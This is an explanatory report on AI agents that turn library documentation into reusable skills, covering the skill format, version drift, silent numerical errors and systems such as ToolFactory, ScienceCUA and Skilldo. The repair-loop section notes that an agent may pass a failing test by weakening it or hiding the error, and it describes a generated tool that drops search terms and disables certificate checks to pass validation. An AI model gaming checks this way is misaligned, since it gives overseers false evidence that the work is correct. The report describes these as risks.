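# AI agents that write tool-use skills from library documentation, and the risks of unreviewed code

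## Skills, library documentation and why agents combine them

An AI agent that writes code using a software library can also write down how to use the library, so that it does not have to work this out again. The written package is called a skill. A documentation-based skill is one the agent writes from the library's documentation rather than from the model's memory or the agent's own past runs.

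The need typically arises in scientific work, when a researcher asks an agent to analyse measurements with a particular Python library. Perhaps only a few dozen laboratories use the library, so the model's training data contained very little code for it and the model has little to work from. Or the library is popular but has changed since the model was trained, with a function renamed or a parameter given a new default. The model may then write fluent code for a version that the researcher does not have.

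*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) measured the second problem on 29 versions of three widely used scientific libraries, NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch. It divided each library's API (the functions, classes and parameters that other programs use) into a part that stayed the same across versions and a part that changed, which made up 33% to 71% of the API, depending on the library. All 13 models did worse on the changing part, mostly on the newest releases. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 5 to 10 percentage points. Telling the models which version to write for made no measurable difference, but adding a description of the function from its documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points.

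These models had no tools, and a real agent could have looked the function up. But an agent checks the documentation only when something suggests a gap in its knowledge, as Cipollone and colleagues point out, and an outdated call that still runs gives no such sign.

Even with the right documentation, models can write code that fails. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the details of 270 real API changes and asked for example code. With only a short description of the change, about three quarters of the examples adopted it, and 43% of those ran. With the full documentation, 66% ran. The models were small or old, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, so current models probably have less trouble. More of the code ran when models were prompted to check their first attempt against the documentation and rewrite it.

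Agents spend time reading, trying, checking and rewriting, and a skill lets them do that work once. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), a study from ByteDance and two Beijing universities, makes this case for whole code repositories, where working out the conventions again for every task is costly and unreliable. In its trial on ten repositories, skills helped most on the tasks where agents did worst without them, as one would expect if skills mainly supply knowledge that the model lacks.

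### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

In this report, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop, executing code, reading files and calling other software until it has finished a task. The harness is the program around the model that gives it files, commands and skills; Claude Code and Codex CLI are examples. A tool is a single function or command that the agent can call, such as a web search or a file write. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an agent loads when a task needs it. A skill may involve several tools in a set order, and it remains available for later tasks, unlike a plan, which an agent makes for one task and then drops.

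Physically a skill is a folder. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published definition of the format, requires only one file in it, SKILL.md. A skill for an invented library, tidefit, that fits tidal cycles to sea-level records might look like this:

```
tidefit/
├── SKILL.md                  name, description, instructions
├── scripts/
│   └── fit_harmonics.py      code that the agent can run
├── references/
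│   └── parameters.md         notes on each parameter
└── assets/
    └── station_template.csv  a blank input file
```

SKILL.md opens with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The description should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow as text in any form.

The agent loads a skill in stages. At startup, the harness puts only the name and description of every installed skill into the model's context, the text the model can read as it works. This takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). If a description fits the task, the agent reads that skill's full SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens reference files and runs scripts only when it needs them. With a hundred skills installed, the agent starts with roughly 10,000 tokens of descriptions instead of up to half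 a million tokens of instructions.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for working with PDF forms. The model, Claude, recognizes that the task involves a PDF, reads the skill's SKILL.md, and then reads a second file, referenced there, about filling in forms. The skill also contains a Python script that extracts a form's fields, which Claude can run without loading the script or the PDF into context. This saves tokens and makes the step repeatable, but it also means that a script can run many times after its creation without any model or person reading it.

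Staged loading solves the problem of storing skills better than the problem of choosing among them. According to *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, agents can get worse at choosing skills when a flat list grows to somewhere between tens and hundreds. An agent may overlook a skill with a vague description or load it for the wrong task.

### A formal definition

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey that draws on 65 papers about agentic skills, define a skill as a set of four parts:

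S = (C, π, T, R)

- C is the applicability condition, C: O × G → {0, 1}. It takes what the agent observes (O) and its current goal (G) and returns 1 if the skill suits the situation and 0 if it does not. Real systems often compute a score between 0 and 1 and apply a threshold.
- π is the executable policy, π: O × H → A ∪ Σ. From the present observation and the history so far (H) it produces the next step. That step is either an action from the set A or another skill from the library Σ, so one skill can call another. The policy may consist of plain instructions, code, a trained controller or a mixture.
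- T is the termination condition, T: O × H × G → {0, 1}. It returns 1 when the skill has finished, whether or not it succeeded.
- R is the reusable interface, R = (name, params, returns): what to call the skill, what to pass to it and what comes back.

A skill needs all four parts. Without C, it cannot be matched to a task, and without π, it is only a label. If T is missing, the caller has no signal to resume, and if R is missing, other programs cannot call the skill.

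In the tidefit folder, the description serves as C, and the instructions and script together make up π. The specification is looser about the other two parts. It requires a name but no list of parameters or return values, and it does not require an author to state when the job is done. Jiang and colleagues allow for this, since the surrounding system may supply C and T. Their definition does not require a skill to be correct. T marks the end of a procedure, so a skill that computes the wrong number and then stops satisfies all four conditions.

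### From Voyager to an open format

The idea of agent skills predates the folder format now used for them. Jiang and colleagues trace it to theories of procedural memory in psychology and to reinforcement learning, where "options" are reusable courses of action with their own starting and stopping conditions. The best-known early example among language-model agents is Voyager (2023), which played Minecraft. It wrote JavaScript functions, tested them in the game, and kept the ones that worked in a library it could search by plain-language description. CREATOR, also from 2023, had models write new tools on demand, separating the abstract reasoning about a problem from the code. Anthropic introduced skills as folders of ordinary files in 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. GitHub Copilot uses much the same layout, as Awesome Copilot's *agent skills* shows.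 Some libraries now ship their own skills. Agentic Software Engineering's *Skills* gives the example of FastAPI, a framework for web services, and describes a program that keeps such skills matched to the installed versions.

Where a library's maintainers ship no skill, the agent has to write one, and the documentation is the obvious place to start.

### What Sphinx produces

Many Python libraries build their documentation sites with Sphinx, a program that combines hand-written pages with comments from the code. Sphinx reads the code through an extension called autodoc, which imports the library and extracts each function's signature and docstring. The signature is the function's name and its parameters, with their order and default values. The docstring is the explanatory text that programmers put at the top of a function, often with a list that explains each parameter.

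An automatically extracted signature comes from the code, so it matches the release from which Sphinx built the page. Hand-written descriptions can fall out of date, and the Sphinx tutorial *Automatic documentation generation from code* starts with one that no longer matches its function. However, autodoc cannot inspect functions in modules written in C, so it relies on the programmer to put the signature in the first line of the docstring. This matters for numerical libraries, which do much of their work in compiled code. By default, autodoc also leaves out any function without a docstring, so a working function may not appear on the site at all.

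Runnable examples are the easiest part for an agent to copy. Sphinx can test them with another extension, doctest, which runs the examples on a page and compares what they print with the output shown there. But maintainers have to turn this on, they can exempt individual examples, and by default an ellipsis in the expected output matches any text. A published example may therefore have been tested recently or not run for years.

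Sphinx's most convenient output for a program is the index, a file called objects.inv that Sphinx writes every time it builds a website. According to sphobjinv's *Sphinx Objects.inv Syntax*, the file begins with the project's name and version number, then gives each documented object's name, type and location. An agent can fetch this one file instead of following links from page to page. However, the index lists what the site documents, which can differ from what the library contains. Cipollone and colleagues found that torch.Size, part of PyTorch since its earliest releases, did not appear in the official documentation until July 2024. They therefore checked each index against the installed library, and in 3.4% of cases could not reconcile the two.

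An agent may also read documentation for the wrong version of a library. Read the Docs (2025), a documentation hosting service, gives each version of a project's documentation its own web address. Read the Docs' *Versions* describes two special labels, "stable", which follows the most recent release, and "latest", which follows the code still under development. A project's bare address leads to "latest" unless the maintainers change the setting, so an agent that starts there may read about functions that the researcher's copy does not yet have. A banner can warn human visitors, but it helps an agent only if the harness keeps it when converting the page to text.

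A program can reliably read names, page addresses, version numbers and most signatures if it has the right version. It cannot reliably read units, the assumptions behind a statistical method, or the conditions under which a result is meaningless, because these are described in prose, which Sphinx copies without checking. A language model can interpret the prose, which is usually why people want an agent for the job, but it can make mistakes of interpretation that copying a signature avoids.

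### Version drift, silent errors and saved mistakes

Version drift is the growing mismatch between a skill, or a model's memory, and a software library that has changed since. It can affect even a skill that was correct when the agent wrote it. According to *Dynamic Agent Skills*, this happens because a fixed skill library keeps its author's standard of correctness from the time of writing, while the tools and models around it change. *Repo2Skill-Evo* adds that after a new release, the old skill still loads and gives the same guidance, with no sign that the software has changed. The skill format does not require an author to record which release a skill describes, although its optional fields leave room for it.

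Drift is least harmful when it makes the code fail. If the new release has removed a function, the call fails, and the agent gets an error message and can go back to the documentation. A silent error, where the code runs normally but gives a wrong result, is worse.

A silent error can occur without drift, and it can be very small. The measurements 2, 4 and 6 have a mean of 4, and their squared distances from the mean add up to 8. NumPy's standard deviation function by default divides that sum by the number of values, 3, and takes the square root, which gives 1.63. The equivalent function in pandas, a library for tables of data, divides by one less than the number of values and gives 2. The pandas method is the usual choice for estimating the spread of a population from a sample. If a skill recommends the NumPy default for that purpose, the code returns a plausible number of the right type,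 with no warning. A skill that had been correct would produce the same kind of error if a library changed its default between releases.

Such a mistake in a one-off script spoils one analysis, but in a skill it recurs in every later task that uses the faulty line, including those of other agents that load the folder.

On an ordinary computer, a program runs with the rights of the user who starts it, so a skill's script can usually read, change or delete whatever that user can, unless the harness confines it to a sandbox (an isolated environment with limited access to files, networks and passwords). Jiang and colleagues warn that a malicious skill can do anything "within the agent's permission scope". A script written in good faith can also do damage within that scope if a line meant to delete temporary files names the wrong folder. The skill format also has an experimental field, allowed-tools,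 that lists the tools pre-approved to run.

Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to read every bundled file before using a skill from a less trusted one. This advice is meant for skills written by strangers. A skill that a researcher's own agent has just written from the official documentation does not look like a stranger's code, so it is easy to run without reading.

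## How an agent turns documentation into a tested skill

An agent that writes a skill from documentation must choose which version of the library to describe, find the right pages and extract the facts that code depends on. It then identifies the tasks users are likely to want, writes instructions and scripts for them, and runs these in a clean environment until they work. Before saving the skill, it should record where the contents came from. Real systems merge or skip some of these steps, and they differ most in what counts as evidence that a skill works.

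An invented Python library, `labstats`, illustrates the process on a small scale. It summarises laboratory readings, and its `spread` function computes a standard deviation.

### Fixing the version and collecting the pages

The skill has to work with the copy of the library on the researcher's computer, so the agent first checks which version is installed. This takes one command with pip, Python's package installer. If the installed version is labstats 1.4.2, the agent looks for the 1.4.2 documentation, and it can confirm the match by checking the version number in the documentation site's index file.

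Sometimes no manual is available for the installed version. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Science CUA*, built skills for six scientific programs, and for four of them the manual described a different version from the installed one. Their guide to Celestia, an astronomy program, covered version 1.6.1 when 1.7.0 was installed, and their guide to the proof assistant Lean covered 4.26 when 4.14 was installed. With an open-source Python library, the agent can often avoid this mismatch by downloading the source code of the right release and building the manual from it with Sphinx.

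Documentation can also be too long for a model to read at once. The reference manual of GRASS GIS, a mapping program, has 1,468 pages and 12.2 million characters, or very roughly 3 million tokens. The largest context window among the four models that Li and colleagues used holds 1.05 million tokens. An agent therefore has to select pages, or work through them in batches, before it knows which details later tasks will need.

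A page can also look complete in a browser but be nearly empty when a program downloads it, because the browser fetches the content separately. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *ToolFactory* when they downloaded 347 documents about web services. They kept 167 and discarded the rest, which had no usable content and were mostly index pages. In *docs-ingestor*, smestern's published skill for learning niche scientific libraries, the agent depends less on any one site because it combines the Sphinx pages with the library's entry in PyPI (the public index of Python packages), its README file, its example folders and signatures from the source code.

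### From a documentation entry to a draft

For labstats, the entry that matters might look like this, in shortened form:

```
labstats.spread(values, ddof=0)

    Standard deviation of a list of numbers.

    Parameters:
      values   the numbers
      ddof     the divisor is n − ddof, where n is the number of values

    Returns:   float

    >>> spread([2, 4, 6])
    1.632993161855452
```

The agent extracts the signature, the meaning of ddof, its default of 0, and the example. NumPy and pandas use different default divisors, and setting ddof=1 here would give 2 for these three numbers.

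For a real library, the agent should also extract warnings and conventions from the documentation, since a function's signature rarely shows them. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), an open library of 163 skills for research agents, gives the example of pysam, a Python library for DNA sequence files. Its functions count positions from 0, but an agent that sees only a parameter called "start" may count from 1 and fetch a stretch of DNA that is off by one base.

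Documentation is mostly a list of functions, whereas users arrive with tasks, so the agent has to infer one from the other. It might reason that a researcher who has weighed the same sample three times wants to know how much the readings vary, and that spread is the function for this. That is a sensible guess. However, three weighings are only a sample, so the usual choice would be ddof=1. The entry never mentions this. An agent with a working example in front of it may simply keep the default, and its SKILL.md might then read:

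```
---
name: labstats
description: Measures how much repeated laboratory readings vary, using
  the labstats library. Use for the spread or standard deviation of
  replicate measurements in a CSV file.
compatibility: Requires Python 3 and labstats 1.4.2
metadata:
  source: labstats 1.4.2 documentation, API page, entry for spread
  written: "2026-12-01"
---

# Spread of repeated readings

1. Check that the column holds only numbers, one reading per row.
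2. Run: python scripts/column_spread.py FILE COLUMN
3. Report the result in the same unit as the readings.

Do not use this skill for fewer than two readings.
```

The header may contain only six fields (name, description, license, compatibility, allowed-tools and metadata), and Kassis and colleagues note that any other top-level field is an error. The library version and the source therefore go under compatibility and metadata.

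*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) sets out 17 practices for skill authors that are useful for checking the instructions. Among other things, a skill should state which tasks it covers and which it does not, what the agent needs before it starts, and how to check the finished result. The labstats draft covers the first two briefly but has no check on the final number.

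The script does the work:

```python
"""Print the spread of one column of a CSV file."""
import csv
import sys

from labstats import spread

def column_spread(path, column):
    with open(path, newline="") as f:
        values = [float(row[column]) for row in csv.DictReader(f)]
    return spread(values)

if __name__ == "__main__":
    print(column_spread(sys.argv[1], sys.argv[2]))
```

The call spread(values) leaves ddof at 0. A reader who knows statistics could spot that in the script, but SKILL.md doesn't mention a divisor, so someone who reads only the instructions would have no way to notice it.

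### Running, repairing and saving

The agent now installs labstats 1.4.2 in a clean environment, a fresh Python installation containing only the library and the packages it requires. On the researcher's own setup, the script might work only because another package happens to be installed. A clean environment only separates packages, so it does not replace a sandbox.

A typical first test writes a small file, runs the script's function on it and looks at what comes back:

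```python
from column_spread import column_spread

def test_column_spread(tmp_path):
    data = tmp_path / "readings.csv"
    data.write_text("mass\n2\n4\n6\n")
    result = column_spread(data, "mass")
    assert isinstance(result, float)
    assert result > 0
```

This is an execution test, which checks that code runs and returns output of the expected form. The function returns 1.63 and the test passes, but it would also pass if the function returned 2. A stricter agent might compare the result with the example in the documentation, but that example also uses the default. To catch the mistake, the agent would need a reference-value test, which compares the output with an answer known from an independent source.

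If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, changes something and runs the test again. It may fix the code, but it may also get a pass by weakening the test or by making the script hide the error and return something anyway. After a long debugging session, the agent can also succeed by using details that are in its context but that it never wrote into the skill. The obvious remedy is a final run in a new session where the agent has only the saved folder.

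Provenance is the record of which source, version and process a skill or a line in it came from. The labstats header names a page and an entry, so a person can look up the source. *Repo2Skill-Evo* goes further by having its agent log the source file and function behind each claim, and a program then checks that these exist in the repository. The skill set fails if too large a share of the references cannot be traced. Its designers acknowledge that a reference can be real while the advice around it is wrong. They leave that problem to an expert, who picks the better of two candidate skill sets and revises it. In the labstats skill, every line traces correctly to the documentation.

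Other designs keep the record with the skill. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026), for example, produces packages that contain their own provenance and tests.

The natural time to check a skill is just before the agent saves its folder. Jiang and colleagues consider this verification, rather than writing the skill, the main obstacle now. According to *Dynamic Agent Skills*, skill libraries that apply a real check before admitting a skill usually do better than those that accept whatever the agent proposes, although more checking does not always help further.

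People use "check" to mean very different things. In docs-ingestor, the "Verify the Result" step only confirms that the new reference document exists. For the skills they write themselves, Kassis and colleagues usually start from a model's draft, review the text by hand, and try out the workflow if they have the software for it. They call this authoring and maintenance, not validation of the science.

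### ToolFactory: from web documentation to single functions

ToolFactory produces tools rather than whole skills. Each tool is a Python function that sends one kind of request, such as a search of a chemical database, to a web service. The 167 documents in the collection describe 744 endpoints, which are web addresses that each accept one kind of request. The documents follow no common format, and GPT-4o classed 24 as fully organised, 134 as partly organised and 9 as unorganised.

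A language model reads a document and fills in a fixed form with the address of each endpoint, its parameters and a short description. An ordinary script then turns the form into a function. Ni and colleagues adapted a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to do the reading. They trained 20 artificial tokens to put in front of each document in place of about 572 tokens of written instructions, and left the model itself unchanged.

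They counted a tool as valid if it met two conditions when they ran it with example values:

- The server replied with status code 200, the standard signal that a web request succeeded.
- The content was neither empty nor an error message, in the judgement of GPT-4o.

On 34 documents held back for testing, which covered 117 endpoints, the adapted model found 66, and 26 of the resulting tools passed. GPT-3.5 found 84 endpoints, but only 25 of its tools passed. Even the forms that GPT-4o had filled in and human experts had checked yielded only 50 working tools out of 117, so reading the documentation accurately was not enough.

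Ni and colleagues attribute most of the problems to wrong parameter values, which they say caused 30% to 55% of the adapted model's tools to fail. The range is wide because half of its 40 failures were abnormal server replies, which could result from either a wrong value or a server fault. Such errors are easy to make with scientific databases. A page may list an "ID" as a parameter without specifying which database it comes from, and the same sugar molecule has one identifier in GlyTouCan and another in PubChem. A current model would probably fill in the forms better than these did, but it could not extract a value that the page leaves out.

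Ni and colleagues addressed this by reusing values that had worked elsewhere. For a parameter with no known value, their program tries the values of the five parameters with the most similar descriptions and the five with the most similar names. They tested this on 92 tools for research on glycans, the sugar chains found on many proteins and cells. ToolFactory had produced the tools, which had all passed validation, for jobs such as searching databases, converting between notations and drawing structures. The researchers hid the tools' parameter values and tried to recover them. Reusing values got 33 tools working again, against 17 when GPT-4o guessed, with up to ten guesses per tool.

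"Working" here means only that the tool met the two conditions, and a sample tool in the paper shows how little that can require. The tool is a function that searches a database of Pokémon cards. If the server rejects the search, the function repeats the request without the search terms and returns whatever arrives. A general list of cards would have status code 200 and plenty of content but would not answer the question. GPT-4o would have little basis for rejecting this reply, since its instructions include the description of the service and the reply but not the query. The function also turns off certificate checking for its first request, so it would accept a reply from an impostor server. Anyone who reads the dozen or so lines of code can see both choices, but neither counts against the tool in validation, and the retry can turn a failed search into a pass.

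### ScienceCUA: quotations first, then practice

Li and colleagues built ScienceCUA, which works with programs that people operate through windows and menus. The agent receives screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. Besides Celestia, GRASS GIS and Lean, the programs were KAlgebra (a graphing calculator), ChimeraX (for molecular structures) and TeXstudio (for writing scientific documents).

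The system splits each manual into passages at its headings and records the location of every passage. Separate agents then use these passages to write References and Skills. A Reference lists information to look up, such as commands, syntax rules or keyboard shortcuts. A Skill describes a procedure. To write a Skill, one agent lists tasks that the manual supports, another works out the actions for each task and what should appear on the screen, and a third groups related action sequences into a general procedure. Ordinary code checks the output at every stage. It rejects any text citation whose quotation does not match the manual exactly, which prevents an agent from inventing a source.

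Grok-4.6 succeeded most often when it had both Skills and References. Its average success rate was 37.5% with neither, 40.1% with Skills alone, 40.6% with References alone and 44.7% with both. In one KAlgebra task, the agent had five turns to load a file that defines a vector, multiply that vector by another and store the result. With References only, it ran out of turns looking for the menu command that loads a file. With Skills only, it loaded the file but used function names that KAlgebra did not recognise. With both, it finished the task after noticing that its first result was a vector instead of a single number.

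Li and colleagues also compared the skills with the simpler approach of putting the documentation itself into the model's context. For GRASS GIS and ChimeraX they could include only a selection of pages. The figures are average success rates across the six programs, in percent:

| Model | No help | Documentation in context | Skills and References | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 38.8 | 42.0 | 45.3 | – |
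| GLM-5.2 | 15.9 | 17.4 | 21.9 | – |
| Grok-4.6 | 37.5 | 40.9 | 44.7 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.4 | 53.3 | 57.2 | 65.8 |

Skills and References beat the raw documentation with all four models, and the agents needed 21% to 29% less time. These gains come from a small number of tasks, though. GPT-5.5 solved 11 more of the 168 tasks with the skills than without, and nine of the 11 were in KAlgebra and Celestia. It gained nothing in Lean or TeXstudio. The Lean guide covers general proof methods, while the tasks require particular theorems, and many TeXstudio tasks depend on information from other programs.

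The agent made mistakes when the documentation described an older version of the software than the one installed. The KAlgebra handbook was for a release that could plot a surface only if the user wrote its height as a function of x and y. The agent copied this restriction into the skill accurately and cited it correctly. When a task asked for a sphere, the agent followed the skill and plotted only the upper half, although the installed version would have accepted the equation of the whole sphere. In Celestia, the agent used all five of its actions searching for a window that the newer version no longer had, although the right button was on the screen from the start.

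The last column of the table shows the results after the system practised. Li and colleagues wrote 108 practice tasks, separate from the 168 test tasks. When the agent fails a practice task, a model studies the screenshots to find the cause. If the agent misread the screen or clicked in the wrong place, the model leaves the library unchanged. If an entry is wrong or incomplete, the model rewrites it. If an entry is missing, the model returns to the official documentation and writes one if it finds support there. A new session then attempts the task with the new or rewritten entry and no record of the earlier attempts, so the entry has to be sufficient on its own.

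The system accepts a change after one success if no other task has led to a change in the same entry. If several tasks have, it merges their changes and reruns all of those tasks. This process removed the outdated restriction from KAlgebra's plotting skill, and three test tasks that had failed with the old skill then succeeded. For GRASS GIS, practice showed that the library listed the command for drawing map features but omitted the options for colour, line width and symbol size, which a new Reference supplied.

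Success rates rose by a further 9.9 points for Grok-4.6 and 8.7 for GPT-5.5, more than the original documentation-based library had added. GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, gained less, solving 75.2% of the tasks unaided and 77.3% with the practised library. Li and colleagues suggest that models may already have learned much of this public documentation in training. They expect larger gains for private or little-known software but have not tested this.

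### Skilldo: six stages, later seven

Skilldo, an open-source program from SkillDoAI, is closer to what an individual researcher might use. The user points it at a library's code repository and it writes a SKILL.md. Its original design has six stages:

1. Extract lists the library's functions and classes from the source code.
2. Map collects patterns of use from the library's own test files.
3. Learn gathers context from the documentation and the README.
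4. Create combines these into a SKILL.md.
5. Review has a model look for inaccurate or unsafe content.
6. Test generates code from the patterns in the skill, installs the library and runs the code.

If Review or Test fails, the error goes back to Create, which can retry up to ten times by default. The user can assign a different model to each stage, so the reviewer does not have to be the model that wrote the draft.

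Because Skilldo reads the code as well as the documentation, it can detect where the two disagree. The model marks these conflicts in its draft, along with any function it could not verify from the source. Skilldo removes these notes from the final file and records them only in its log, where the notes on conflicts appear only if the user turns on more detailed logging. Someone who receives only the finished SKILL.md cannot tell which lines the model flagged.

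In SkillDoAI's earlier instructions for the program, the "thorough" mode tested three patterns from each skill. In its later instructions, the mode tests all of them, and a seventh stage, "facts", comes before Create. This stage condenses the findings into a short table that includes negative statements, presumably to stop the model from writing about features that the library lacks. In both versions, SkillDoAI suggests that users whose tests keep failing try fewer patterns or skip testing for a first pass.

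By default, Skilldo installs the library from the public package registry, while the quick-start instructions have the user copy the current code from the repository. The skill can therefore describe unreleased code but be tested against the last release. The tests run by default in a temporary folder on the user's own machine, and using a container (a form of sandbox) is optional. The temporary folder keeps the installation tidy but does not stop the generated code from reaching other files.

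SkillDoAI has published skills for more than 28 libraries, all well known, such as NumPy, pandas and Django. It gives no figures on whether agents do better with these skills, and one would expect the smallest benefit for popular libraries. It advises reviewing the output, which it calls "a starting point, not a finished product".

### What each system accepts as proof

The labstats skill, with its unsuitable default, would get different results under the three systems. It would pass ToolFactory's test, which requires only that the call succeed and return something that is neither empty nor an error. This test catches dead addresses and many unusable parameter values, but it doesn't check whether the answer fits the question.

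Skilldo's tests would catch a misspelled function or a parameter that the library has dropped, which are common faults in model-written code. They would probably pass the labstats skill, because the model that writes the test works from the same draft, and nothing in that draft indicates that the result should be 2 instead of 1.63. The reviewing model might flag the default, but only by drawing on its general knowledge, since neither the source code nor the documentation of labstats mentions the statistical problem.

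The skill would also pass ScienceCUA's quotation check, because the documentation does give 0 as the default. The practice stage could reveal the mistake, but only if one of the tasks asked for an estimate from the readings 2, 4 and 6 and had 2 as its answer. Someone who knows the answer has to write that task. For ScienceCUA, researchers who knew each program reviewed and carried out all 108 practice tasks by hand. Even expert answers need checking. When Li and colleagues audited the existing benchmark of 169 tasks, they had to correct the task statement or the expected answer in 12 of them, including one that confused a sphere's diameter with its radius. Few people could write such tasks for a library that only a few dozen laboratories use, which is also the kind of library where a documentation-based skill could help most.

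## Experiments on code written with and without documentation

A skill written from documentation can help only if the documentation improves the code that a model writes. Researchers can test this without building any skills by giving a model the same programming task with and without documentation in its prompt, running the code, and comparing the results. They can also leave out parts of the documentation to learn which parts an agent should copy into a skill.

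### Four less common libraries

*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied four Python libraries that models had probably seen little of in training. Polars and Ibis handle tabular data, GeoPandas handles maps, and Ivy offers one interface to several machine-learning libraries. Fewer than 100,000 code files on GitHub import each of them, while more than five million import pandas. Together, the four libraries had 1,017 functions with a documented example the researchers could use.

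The researchers turned one example per function into a code-completion task. For Ivy's addition function, the model was given code that creates the arrays [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6], and the expected output, [5, 7, 9], and had to supply the missing line. A program ran the completed code and compared its output with the expected one. This is stricter than an execution test, because code that runs but returns the wrong result fails.

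The models were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. They did the tasks without documentation, and again with the five pages that a keyword search ranked highest. On Polars, the average pass rate rose from 18% to 59%, a relative gain of 220%. On Ivy, it rose from 41% to about 76%, a smaller relative gain of 83%. Ivy's functions resemble those of PyTorch and TensorFlow, so the models could often guess how to call them. Documentation helped even with pandas, where the pass rate rose from 56% to 80%.

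The search step caused some of the remaining failures. In one Polars task, the search returned the pages for both starts_with and ends_with, and the larger Qwen model chose the wrong function. It solved the task when it received only the correct page. When given only the correct page for every task, it passed between 79% and 90% of them, depending on the library. But no model could use ewm_std, a Polars function with eight parameters, even when given the correct page.

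These results show roughly the most that documentation could help these models, because each page contained the example from which the researchers had made the task. The page did not show the example's output, but a model could often pass by finding the missing line and copying it. Chen and colleagues chose this set-up to measure the upper limit. A scientist's own problem will seldom match the manual so closely. The models are also old, and current ones would probably solve more of the tasks without documentation.

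### Which parts of a page help

Chen and colleagues then deleted one part of every page at a time. Without the code examples, the larger Qwen model's pass rate fell from 66–82% to 22–39%. Much of this loss came from the search, which relied on matching code with code and now placed the right page among the top five for at most a third of the tasks. When the researchers supplied the right page directly, removing its example still lowered the pass rate, but only to 56–84%. Deleting the description made little difference for most models, and deleting the parameter list sometimes helped slightly.

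The researchers also planted mistakes in the documentation. Adding a false prefix to the function's name in the description and parameter list lowered GPT-4o-mini's pass rate by 3% in relative terms, while the same prefix in the code example lowered it by 37%. Inventing an extra parameter lowered the four models' pass rates by only 2% to 6%, and renaming all the parameters lowered them by 5% to 14%. Python usually lets a programmer pass values by position, so a call can work even if the programmer has the parameter names wrong. Errors in the text had little effect largely because the models followed the example instead. For the same reason, a model could miss a correct warning in the text.

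Since the example usually contained the answer, these tests could hardly fail to show that examples matter. A smaller test on 133 Ivy functions avoided the problem. Each of these functions had several documented examples, so the researchers could make the task from one and put a different one on the page. They also added a fifth model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which reasons at length before it answers. The figures are pass rates in percent:

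| Model | No documentation | Page with a different example | Page without an example | Different example alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | 55.6 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.6 | 78.9 | 82.7 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6 | 69.2 | 79.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 44.4 | 66.2 | 78.2 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.9 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 74.4 |

Documentation still helped every model, which is better evidence for its value than the headline gains. But the two weakest models did 10 to 12 points better with no example than with one that didn't fit, whose settings they tended to copy. The larger Qwen model also copied the padding option "VALID" from the example on the page in a task that needed "SAME". After the researchers added four more examples, two with each option, it chose correctly. The reasoning model got two more of the 133 tasks right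 with the example, too few to mean much.

In the labstats documentation, likewise, a second example with ddof=1 might be enough to make the agent consider which divisor the researcher needs.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, tested the parts of documentation on functions that were new or had changed since December 2023. They kept only tasks that the model had failed three times without help and that a stronger model could solve with it. For their main model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, this left 1,670 tasks. About a quarter involved scientific libraries such as astropy for astronomy and RDKit for chemistry. Success rates depended heavily on what the prompt contained:

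| Information about the function | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Explanation of how it works | 3.2 |
| Name and parameters | 43.0 |
| Source code | 50.0 |
| Usage examples | 67.2 |
| Usage examples, name and parameters | 69.5 |
| All of these | 71.4 |

The explanation alone probably did so badly because it can omit the function's name, and a solution counted only if it called that function. Examples also beat names and parameters by 18 to 25 points on all six models in the study, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters.

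Adding the parameter list to the examples raised success on functions that had changed from 61.2% to 71.4%, but made almost no difference for entirely new functions. An example may not use the parameter that changed, so skills for a library with frequent releases should include the current signature as well as working code.

The examples and tasks in this experiment also overlapped somewhat, because GPT-5-mini was given the examples when it wrote the tasks. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with fresh ones, success rates fell but the main findings held. Their check confirmed that the code ran and called the function much as the reference solution did but, unlike Chen and colleagues' check, did not compare the program's final output with the right answer.

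Without examples, a model can fail to use functions correctly even when it has complete descriptions of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, gave models the signature and description of every function that a task required. On 187 tasks with numba-cuda, a new library for programming graphics processors, DeepSeek-V3 solved 30% on the first try without this information and 39% with it. A smaller model failed on a task with ndonnx, another new library. Its prompt included the description of the multiply function, which said that at least one input must be an ndonnx array, and the description of the function that makes such arrays. The model still passed in an ordinary array, and the code crashed.

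That result looks at odds with Chen and colleagues' Ivy test, where pages without examples worked well, but the tasks differed. An Ivy task needed one call to a function that resembled familiar ones elsewhere, and the surrounding code had already prepared its inputs. Zhang and colleagues' tasks often required several unfamiliar functions in the right combination. An agent that writes a skill for a scientific workflow usually faces tasks like Zhang and colleagues', so a list of signatures will probably not be enough.

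### Finding the information and following it

In most of these tests, the researchers gave the model the right information, but an agent has to find it. When Liu and colleagues had their model rely on a search instead, its success rate with all the kinds of information fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. Even on 960 tasks where the search found the right function, the model did 6.4 points worse than when it received the complete information on that function alone. The search may have returned only some of the relevant text, or the other functions in the results may have distracted the model. A skill that already contains the few relevant functions would avoid some of this loss.

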